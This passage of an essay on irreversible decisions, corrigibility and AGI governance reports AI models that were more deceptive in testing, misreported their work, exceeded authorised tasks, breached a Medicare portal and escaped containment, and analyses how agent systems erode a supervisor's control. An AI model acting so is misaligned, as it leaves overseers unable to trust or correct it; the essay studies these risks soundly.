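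*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suggests making the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose its plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the system first gives a person who knows whether the plan is good the chance to block it, the average rises to 8. The extra 4 is an option value, like the one in the land development example.

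The benefit of deferring depends on the person's judgment. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, deferring is worth 8 − 12*q*, which is better than acting immediately only if *q* is below one third. A system that was certain its plan was good would have no incentive to defer, so this approach may fail when people most need it, which is when the system is confident but wrong.

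For an institution, the nearest equivalent is to protect elections, courts and the amendment procedure while leaving other rules open to change. Both designs allow bad corrections as well as good ones. A perfectly corrigible AI would obey whoever controlled it, including someone who had seized control. Designers therefore also have to decide who may order a correction and how others can challenge it.

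### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on the 28th, citing the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

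Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in another respect, giving up less often when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two results may be connected, since a system that persists through obstacles may also treat a limit on its authority as an obstacle. If so, developers cannot add corrigibility to a more capable agent without losing some of its usefulness.

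The decision shows that testing before release can catch a problem, and that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss as a result. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, 2026), so the delay to its products was short. But the tests could only find deception that the model failed to hide, so they do not show whether similar tests would catch a system able to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

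OpenAI's agents also caused harm outside the company. In June 2026, one of them breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Free Press Journal reports that two other OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

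Rai describes the system in the Australian case as experimental, so a safeguard that applied only at public release would have come too late. The risk began when the developer let the system act where it could reach other people's computers. Founders of an institution can make the same mistake if they focus on the day its charter takes effect, because a preparatory body may hire staff and make commitments before then.

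These incidents fit Barak's prediction that smaller failures would come before any catastrophe, and OpenAI responded to them by pausing some training of its most capable models on tasks that use external tools. But trial and error works only if people who can act on an error learn about it. The Australian government could not investigate the breach because it did not know about it, and for about three months the people responsible for the portal could not respond.

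None of these failures was irreversible in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. OpenAI could still withhold a model or stop a training run, and no system could prevent it from doing so. The cases are therefore good evidence about how developers detect and report errors, but weak evidence about whether anyone could correct a system powerful enough to resist.

### How far the analogy applies to institutions

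Developers can run a model thousands of times, compare versions, and restore an earlier copy if a change goes wrong, but nobody can restore a country this way. Founders can test a voting rule in one agency or adopt an interim arrangement, as Intelsat's members did. But a pilot world authority would resemble Bob's trial as mock dictator, because its officials would know that the members could still leave.

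Institutions are in some ways easier to correct than the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They act through officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, leak a document or join the opposition, and their decisions usually take time to carry out. A founder who assumed that a world authority's mistakes could not be corrected might entrench rules that its members could otherwise have improved.

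People who design institutions often have a stake in the result. Everyone who worked on Mars Observer wanted it to reach Mars, but the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention disagreed about whether the slave trade should survive, and they protected it because some of them profited from it. AI companies face a milder conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own models, because shelving a model loses them money. Yudkowsky's question about what rule you would want an opponent to follow is a useful test. The slave-trade proviso would fail it, and the Security Council veto might too. But the groups that won these protections had enough bargaining power to ignore such a test.

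Unlike a valve, an institution has members who can reinterpret its rules, so a safeguard that works on the first day may become weaker or stronger without being amended. The Security Council, for example, came to treat abstentions as compatible with the Charter's voting rule, which made the veto less obstructive. Judges in Honduras set aside a term limit that its drafters had tried to make permanent.

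Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, analyse how this can happen in groups of AI agents that work together. They imagine a delivery system in which planning agents issue routes, checkers approve them and dispatchers send out vehicles. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. To save time, checkers then learn to keep approved routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, deliveries into the closed region continue.

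No agent has broken a rule or exceeded its permissions. The supervisor's control still operates but no longer stops anything. Ordinary performance measures would not reveal the problem, because deliveries have become faster and remain compliant until someone tries to close a region.

Han and Boyle define the condition that the designers should have preserved. Let *h* stand for the system's history and current state. An intervention *J* is acceptable if

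Risk*ₕ*(*J*) ≤ ε and Service*ₕ*(*J*) ≥ *u*,

where the risk is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect, ε is the highest risk allowed, and *u* is the least useful service that must continue. As the system grows, at least one authorised intervention has to meet both conditions at every step. Shutting everything down meets any limit on risk, but it provides no service. For an institution that people depend on, the power to abolish it may therefore be a poor substitute for a power to correct one part of it.

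In the delivery example, the designers could add a gate that releases a vehicle only with current permission for its region. They would have to install and test it before the old control stopped working. Han and Boyle call this a control handoff. They also propose recording the assumptions behind each control and the events that should prompt a new check. The gate is easy to design once somebody notices the way around the old control, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often supervisors could foresee the need for a handoff.

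American control over communications satellites weakened in a similar way. The American refusal to launch satellites that would compete with Intelsat worked only while Western Europe had no rocket able to put communications satellites into geostationary orbit. Once Europe had Ariane, it could launch its own despite an American refusal.

A world authority could outgrow its safeguards in the same way. Suppose its founders rely on member states to restrain it by withholding contributions. If the authority later earns enough from licence fees, withholding contributions will no longer restrain it. The founders could require it to show, before it takes on a new source of income, that another restraint would be equally effective.

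Han and Boyle also suggest separating the power to restrict a system from the power to restore it. An emergency stop could take effect immediately on limited evidence, while restarting would need new evidence and independent approval. This would be useful against an agency that had abused its powers, but it could be dangerous if officials used an emergency stop to suspend a parliament, because those who wanted to restore the parliament would then have to justify doing so.

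The proposal assumes an authorised supervisor whose decisions the agents cannot alter. A company can sometimes provide one for its own systems. A singleton would have no supervisor above it, so its founders would have to divide power among people inside it or try to build an independent guardian, such as an AI that enforces the constitution.

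## A constitution enforced by AI

Founders who had an AI enforce their constitution would no longer have to trust judges, soldiers or later generations to uphold it, but the AI would also enforce any mistakes it contained. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that such an institution is possible. It argues that AGI would let people preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and build an institution that competently pursued those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

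They claim only that this is feasible and mostly leave open whether anyone will do it. They assume that AI can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, though it need not be superintelligent. They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, which it could have if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to create it.

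### How the enforcement would work

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill briefly describes a scenario in which an AI enforces a constitution. A dominant country, company or world government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing that constitution. The AGI either governs directly or settles disputes for military and police robots that obey the constitution. The founders store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all. From time to time they reload the original to check whether the AIs doing the daily work still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

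A written text leaves gaps, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the goals as one or more minds. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AIs designed to understand what a phrase such as "preserving democracy" requires. In an unclear case, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. Earlier cases could not have changed this copy's values. Its answer might still depend on how somebody summarised the facts, so the institution could start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them argue about the result.

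The stored minds also have to survive intact. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage this would take. Finnveden estimated, from figures for ordinary computer memory, that a stored bit has a chance *q* of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day. A single bit would then have a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. If the computer instead keeps five copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, an error lasts only if at least three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10*q*³. In a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes), the chance of any lasting error in a billion years is then about 1 in 10,000. With three copies of each bit, there would be about two million lasting errors over the same period.

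Keeping this archive at five separate sites, in case of earthquakes or accidental deletion, would bring the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether an institution that used 96 percent of its storage for backups could compete with others. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision makers, would need this much protection. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If the founders had made a mistake in the original, every copy would contain it, and majority voting would preserve it.

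Error correction also cannot stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns, and an AI that governs has to learn. The institution could therefore often reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state. Work that required months of accumulated knowledge would also need supervision. For example, if an AI engineer proposed a new design, copies of itself that had spent much less time on the problem might have to approve it. Other AIs would test the engineer in simulated emergencies and inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

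Tests can miss some inputs that would make an AI misbehave. For example, an AI could behave well until somebody showed it the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but which testers have no practical way to find. Finnveden and his coauthors would supervise a system whenever it encountered such an input. If some argument regularly turned AIs against the founding goals, the institution could keep them from considering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress. Finnveden and his coauthors hope few institutions would choose this.

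Loyal AIs would also produce the energy, run the administration and command the army, so a general strike could not bring the institution down. The institution could assign an AI to watch each person full-time. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain already cost about $10 an hour to rent. The authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could survive an asteroid strike or a supervolcano by spreading its supplies around the world and using energy sources that do not need sunlight.

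Finnveden and his coauthors consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure that AIs would stay faithful. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating. Leaving aside the risk of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and consider a probability of at least 20 percent fairly robust.

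The paper does not conclude that such stability would be good. Badly chosen values could cause a permanent catastrophe, but liberal democracy might need some of the same protection to survive. An institution that could prevent any revolution might still let people change its rules by voting. The paper adds that AIs may have interests of their own, in which case constantly resetting and testing them could be a great wrong in itself.

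### The checks that would disappear

The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. A ruler who never died could have kept up the ban. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

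It is unclear how much correction death has provided. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality alone would not make many regimes permanent.

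New generations also bring new values, even where no ruler holds on to power. MacAskill expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create and perhaps of their own children. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely supported the regime and would not need surveillance. A democracy could do similar damage if each generation gave the next its own moral views. If people in 1700 had been able to do this, many would probably have passed on their acceptance of slavery. Adults might also alter themselves, for instance by making their religious faith immune to future evidence.

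Losing enforcers who might disobey may matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert them. Robots built for total loyalty would not. But human soldiers sometimes violate the constitution. The Honduran soldiers who flew President Zelaya to Costa Rica in 2009 broke their constitution's ban on expelling citizens, and an AI army loyal to the text would have refused. The same AI would also have removed any official who proposed changing the presidential term limit, because the text required it.

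If one power came to control the world, it would have no rivals to pressure it or to be compared with. MacAskill adds that a world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument, and that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even with several powers, the political order could become fixed if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. New technology can disrupt an established order, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread, but such disruption would eventually end once people had invented everything important.

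MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe treaties that AIs would enforce indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. Such a treaty would be stricter than any arrangement covered so far, because the parties could not release each other. The UN's permanent members, by contrast, can give up the veto if all five agree and enough other members support the change.

### Hanson's doubts about permanence

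The economist Robin Hanson (2022) disputes much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but its values also change, and it decays as people modify it. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning does not change.

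Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rely on such a separation. They expect the institution's AIs to drift, and would have it reset and check them. A firm has no equivalent, since it cannot bring back its founder as she was on the first day to inspect the current managers. This is a good reply, but resets protect the original values by limiting what the most powerful systems can learn, so a government run this way might make poor decisions. If it had no rivals, it could make them for a long time without falling.

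Hanson also argues that immortality does not produce a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Somebody would have to conquer the world first. Hanson thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could bring this about, a sudden leap by a single AI past everyone else (often called "foom"), and he considers it unlikely.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he gives three ways it might end. A developer a few months ahead could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit not to attack one another. Or space settlements could turn out to be easy to defend. None requires the sudden leap that Hanson doubts, although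 the first requires very fast progress.

A dominant institution could also come from an agreement, as Finnveden and his coauthors assume. The Baruch negotiations suggest that such an agreement would be hard to reach, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the first risk even to control a single technology. AI that reliably enforced promises might help, but both sides would have to trust it before they had seen it work. The existence of a world hegemon is therefore one of the weaker assumptions in the case for permanence.

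Finally, Hanson argues that even a world government would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. Its founders' mistakes might therefore not last forever, but they could last a billion years, so the founders still have strong reason to be careful.

Hanson's more serious criticism is of MacAskill's remedy. In his book, MacAskill worries that free competition would spread whichever values were best at winning, so he wants institutions strong enough to limit it. He even suggests international rules, modelled on antitrust law, to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power able to limit competition could impose its own values permanently, and that values would probably converge much faster under such a power than under competition. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson explains that he had long worried about a world government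 that decayed, destroyed civilisation or banned the settlement of space, but had missed what he now considers the most worrisome case, a competent world government with bad values.

Hanson is right that an institution meant to prevent lock-in could itself cause it, and MacAskill accepts in a later essay that world institutions may last longer because they have no outside competition. But unchecked competition could also lock in the future. Karnofsky suggests that military rivalry between digital societies might fill most of the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources. Founders would have to compare the two dangers, as with other choices where every option is partly irreversible. The comparison depends on how much central power is needed to prevent competition from leading to such an outcome, and nobody has a good estimate.

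### Doubts about the machinery

The philosopher Michael Plant noticed a tension between this argument and the fears of many AI researchers. They worry that nobody will be able to align a powerful AI, yet permanent institutions would need AIs that stayed aligned for millions of years. Finnveden answered that the two views are compatible. Even Yudkowsky, who fears that people will get only one attempt, thinks they could solve alignment with enough time and unlimited attempts.

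*AGI and Lock-in* adds that a dominant institution would find AI easier to align than today's developers do. It would need only human-level AIs, it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban unaligned rivals, and it could accept small differences between the AIs' values and its own. But it would have these advantages only once it was dominant. If its founders used AI to become dominant, they would have had to rely on it before they had time to test it this thoroughly. OpenAI's difficulties in 2026 with agents that exceeded their instructions suggest that current methods would not be good enough.

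Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a subtler problem. Suppose a civilisation has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument for a design that produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share, and the design actually produces something else. The stored goal has not changed, but the civilisation no longer pursues it. Having other copies check the argument would not help if they had the same flaw.

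Finnveden replied that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology and none on anything resembling ethics. Finnveden himself called this a bad idea, and Dai doubted it would work, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Finnveden agreed that for institutions that want to keep thinking, it is an open question how reliable their reasoning would be. He expects those that take precautions and stay open-minded to get most things right. This is a hope about how inquiry usually goes, and is weaker than the other parts of his case.

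Interpretation would be difficult even without such flaws, as MacAskill's two ghosts show. In 1791 Madison opposed Hamilton's plan for a national bank as unconstitutional. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one because he thought 25 years of practice had settled the question. An institution that reloaded the Madison of 1791 would conclude that the later Madison had drifted, while one that consulted the Madison of 1816 would accept that practice can change a constitution's meaning. The founders would have to choose between these approaches before they started, and having error-checked copies would not help them decide.

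Riedel stressed in the same discussion that the paper mostly argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is desirable or likely. Dai replied that the value lost through lock-in may matter more than whether it is feasible. If the only reliable method wasted 99 percent of the universe's potential value, few people would want to use it, but somebody who cared only about staying in power might.

### Postponing the irreversible

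Some philosophers propose that humanity should put off its largest irreversible decisions until it has thought much harder about them. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints a definition from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in which civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before deciding, for example, whether to spread to the stars. Toby Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years. In Ord's plan, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low and stable level, then reflects, and then sets out to achieve its potential.

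This applies the land planner's strategy of preserving now and deciding later to the whole world. As in land planning, people must learn something by waiting and still be able to act at the end.

Hanson objects on both counts. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up over decades. No single decision rebuilt cities around the car, for instance. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People would also grow used to a static life of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto it, and the reflection might never end.

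Ord's proposal is narrower than the one Hanson attacks. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord wants people to hold back from bold steps that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. He warns that a world government could bring global totalitarianism or make bad values permanent, and he prefers the fewest binding rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. His position answers the charge that he wants to freeze everything, but it does not address gradual change, which could use up humanity's options before the philosophers finish deliberating.

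Any rule that makes the reflection difficult to end, like the nine-tenths vote in the land example, risks a reflection that never ends. Letting a bare majority end it would avoid this, but a bare majority could also end it rashly. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could reach or sustain such a period. It might take authoritarian institutions to stop individuals and groups from pursuing their own interests, and those institutions could be as hard to undo as anything they were meant to postpone.

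The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Long reflection* records a related objection that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, so people cannot finish one before beginning the other. Surveillance, for example, could help the authorities catch someone building a biological weapon, but it could also help them stay in power during the reflection that followed.

How much people would learn is also uncertain. MacAskill regards reason, reflection and empathy as the most important ways to improve moral views, while Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. The history of American slavery offers some support for both views, since abolitionists spent decades persuading people and abolition still took a war. Critics also argue that the terms of the discussion would not be neutral. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* notes that MacAskill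 counts emigration as some evidence that a society is better for the migrants, but does not count higher fertility or faster growth as evidence of moral superiority. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that praising open-mindedness and opposing premature lock-in is not enough if a writer shows little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree about ends and means. Both criticisms apply to the founders of a long reflection, who would have to decide which kinds of contest to allow before the reflection began.

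### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill concedes that a world with no fixed rules would not stay open, because the first group to win a decisive military or economic victory could close it. People may therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Ord similarly suggests locking in a commitment to minimize lock-in.

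Suppose the founders of a world authority have an AI enforce one permanent rule: nobody may punish a person for arguing that a law should change, or stop a person from moving to another self-governing region. The rule looks ideal for entrenchment because it protects debate inside the authority and restores some of the ability to compare governments and move between them that people lose when there are no foreign countries.

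The constitution could still be mistaken in several ways. The founders may not have considered digital minds, which can copy themselves. If "person" includes them, a group could send a million copies to a small region and outvote its residents, but if it excludes them, minds that deserve protection might never get it. The right to argue could help some people dominate others if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, AI gave anyone with enough money a large number of expert persuaders. The right to leave might conflict with the authority's safety, because settlers beyond its reach could build the rival power that Finnveden and his coauthors say it would have to prevent.

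If a constitutional rule turned out to be a mistake, human judges might reinterpret it, as Security Council members did with abstentions. An AI built to preserve the original meaning would keep enforcing the rule. If the AI instead consulted a stored copy of the founders' judgment, that copy might allow an exception. But voters could not remove the copy if it decided badly, so the founders would in effect still be governing.

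The earlier model of safeguards left out the chance that an amendment does harm. Adding it shows when permanence might be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rule is seriously mistaken, and that a mistake costs 100 if it stands and 10 if people correct it. With a permanent rule, the expected loss is 20. If people can amend the rule, suppose they correct a mistake 80 percent of the time, which lowers the expected loss from mistakes to 5.6. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a faction repeals a sound rule, at a cost of *L*. The total expected loss is then

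5.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × *L* = 5.6 + 0.08*L*.

Permanence is better only if *L* is above 180. For most rules, losing a good one is probably no worse than keeping a bad one, so founders should allow amendment. Free debate may be an exception, because without it people would find it harder to notice and correct every other mistake. If the chance of a harmful repeal were only 1 percent, *L* would have to exceed 1,800 for permanence to be better. These numbers are illustrative and assume the AI enforces the rule faithfully.

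The founders could also make less of the rule permanent. The AI might block only laws that ended debate or emigration altogether, while elected legislatures decided who counts as a person, how to limit automated persuasion and where settlers may go. Legislatures could then correct most of the mistakes described above through ordinary legislation. A faction could still try to defeat the rule by changing its definitions, for example by declaring that its opponents were not persons. The AI would therefore have to judge when a change in definition amounted to a repeal.

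## Proposals for an international AGI project with an expiry date

Founders who do not trust themselves to write a permanent rule can make the whole arrangement temporary. Forethought published two notes in January 2026 that recommend this for an international project to build AGI, because such a project might end up governing the world. Forethought describes both as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications.

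### How an AGI project could become a government

Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose orders it will follow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle any question the AI's written constitution left unclear and could change it. The board would then control the first AGI and the systems the project built afterwards.

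The next step depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. The project might soon have a superintelligence able to run nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The board could give power back, for instance by publishing the system, but nobody could force it to.

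This scenario assumes that the AI obeys the board, that progress after AGI is fast and sustained, that the project doesn't depend on outsiders, and that nobody stops it in time. If progress hits bottlenecks or competitors catch up quickly, the project remains one power among several. If the AI is misaligned, the board isn't in control. Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule the scenario out. Even a modest chance of it is a reason for care at the design stage, because the result would be close to a singleton.

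A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over. A national project would have no such overseer, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access to the AI. The members of a coalition can check one another, but a coalition would be harder to restrain from outside. It would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to oppose or correct it.

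Forethought still prefers a coalition, specifically of democracies, because it fears autocracy most. It reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while extending it to all 8 billion people adds far less. But this comparison treats representation mainly as a source of moral diversity. The billions left out would also lack votes to defend themselves, so Forethought wants the project to give them large benefits and credible promises to respect their countries' sovereignty.

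Forethought also proposes fixing each member's share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. It admits that fixed shares might become very disproportionate, as equal votes in the US Senate did when state populations diverged. This is one reason to give the arrangement an end date.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill turns these ideas into a plain-English treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat and expects many details to be wrong, but wants a worked-out plan ready in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to act.

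The treaty has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Members agree not to train the most powerful AI models outside the project without its permission. Other countries that accept the same limit receive part of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade.

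The United States holds 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders together hold 15 percent. The treaty reserves 10 percent for countries that respect the limit and offers 23 percent to later members, including companies. Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States can settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the AI's basic goals, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

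If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 percent, barely enough for a major decision. Everyone except the United States would together have 48 percent, so no major decision could pass without the United States.

But companies get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, and the only check on it would be the requirement for the founders' consent. MacAskill includes this requirement in his summary but leaves it out of the treaty text, probably by oversight. Under that text, the United States could amend the treaty alone, since amendments count as major decisions.

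Two other safeguards are physical and are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. First, half of the computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Second, if technically feasible, the project encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and divides them among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree.

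The treaty is an interim arrangement. The members must make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If they disagree about whether the project has reached AGI, a committee of experts decides.

| Provision | As a safety margin | As a means of later correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes for major decisions | Prevents some rash deployments | Makes the treaty harder to amend |
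| Consent of two thirds of founders | Keeps the United States from deciding alone | Lets four founders block a repair |
| Shared shutdown switches | Limit the harm from a seizure or a dangerous system | Can stop the project but not reform it |
| Divided weights | Make the AI harder to steal | Preserve the partners' bargaining power |
| Deadline for definitive arrangements | None | Reopens every rule |

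Most of these provisions are safety margins, and the voting rules protect any mistakes in the founding design along with the rest of it. MacAskill lists his aims roughly in order of importance, with political feasibility first and avoiding lock-in last.

Like the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among countries, the physical safeguards could work even if the institution failed. If any one leader could use the switches, New Zealand could halt the whole project, but if several had to act together, the United States might seize the data centres first. Dividing the weights protects stored copies better than running ones, because with present methods a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run.

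The deadline is the main means of correction, but MacAskill does not specify what happens if the members miss it. If the interim rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the deadline would apply only to the talks on new rules, and the treaty would not expire. The United States would keep its majority and could block any replacement that needed two thirds of the votes.

### Rules that end unless members renew them

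A reauthorization clause would supply what the draft lacks. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends such clauses for all major new laws and institutions, giving 20 years as an example. He thinks they are most valuable for decisions that people do not yet know enough to make well, including what rights AIs should have, who may use resources in space, and how to govern an AGI project.

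The case for an expiry date rests partly on Jefferson's point that when a law expires, its defenders must win a vote to keep it. MacAskill adds that AI might enforce commitments indefinitely, so a mistaken commitment with no end date could last much longer than in Jefferson's time. Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. He credits the interim status of Intelsat's first agreements with helping to bring in other countries.

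A twenty-year term may be too long. If AI does a century of research in a few years, the important choices could be made before the first renewal. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. The law would then expire sooner if AI progressed faster, though officials who wanted more time could hide some of the computing.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes much shorter terms. As an intelligence explosion begins, the leading country could pause its most advanced AI development for one month, possibly without losing its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders would know more and have better AI advice, and they could extend the pause by another month, then perhaps by several. The leading country could also invite every other country to a one-month constitutional convention, which might adopt a constitution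 for only a year.

This is easier to start than the long reflection, because nobody has to agree at the start to wait for centuries. It also lets people use the latest evidence to set the length of each extension. However, one reader warned that supporters of rapid AI development would see a one-month pause as the first step towards an indefinite one. They would have grounds for that suspicion, since MacAskill's essay presents the possibility of a much longer pause as an advantage.

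Another commenter, Jacob Watts, objected that a convention that fixes the rules for a month and then for a year may gradually lock them in through repeated renewals. This depends largely on who votes on renewal. Short terms offer little protection if the people who govern during the interim period also decide whether to extend it.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In the same essay, MacAskill describes a similar danger, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. They would not need a long-term plan. They might start by securing their own positions and only later entrench particular laws or values, so the point of no return could come well before anyone knew how to make a regime permanent.

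How rulers' risk of losing power changes from term to term matters more than the length of their first term. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first term. If the risk stays at 10 percent, they have only about a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 terms, and eventually they will fall. But if they halve the risk with each new term, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

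Watts notes that such rulers want the same thing throughout and become better able to get it, whereas people deciding whether to keep extending a pause may change their minds as they learn. This is a reason to expect fewer runaway extensions of a pause. Still, a government that polices a ban on AI development acquires powers that it may not want to give up.

### Renegotiating after one side has won

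The deadline in MacAskill's treaty could arrive too late for the same reason. At the founding, the other members have bargaining power because they could refuse to supply chips or chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. Five years after AGI, a superintelligence controlled from Washington might have found ways around all these threats.

The talks would then depend on whether the switches and the divided weights still worked. If they did, the United States would need its partners' cooperation and would have a reason to bargain, as it did when it accepted less control of Intelsat while it still needed other countries to build ground stations. If the switches and divided weights no longer worked, its partners would have only a treaty right to be heard, like the UN members who want to use Article 109.

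MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI makes this problem worse, because the five years begin only when AI can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now. An AI that excelled at research, cyberattacks and weapons design but was still poor at manual work such as plumbing might give its owner a decisive advantage before the five years began. The founders could reduce this risk by starting the talks at an earlier milestone, such as when AI does most of the project's own research, but they would then know less about what they were negotiating over.

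Countries outside the project would be in an even weaker position. The draft promises them profits and sovereignty but gives them no switches, no part of the weights and no guaranteed seat at the renegotiation.

### The case against waiting

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) argues that some agreements have to be made early. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy as long as neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Once it has struck, no insurer will sell the policy. Rival powers can similarly insure each other against losing a race for AI, but only while either side could still lose.

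In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both governments value resources logarithmically, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Taking base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and a single unit has a value of 0. With even odds, the race is worth

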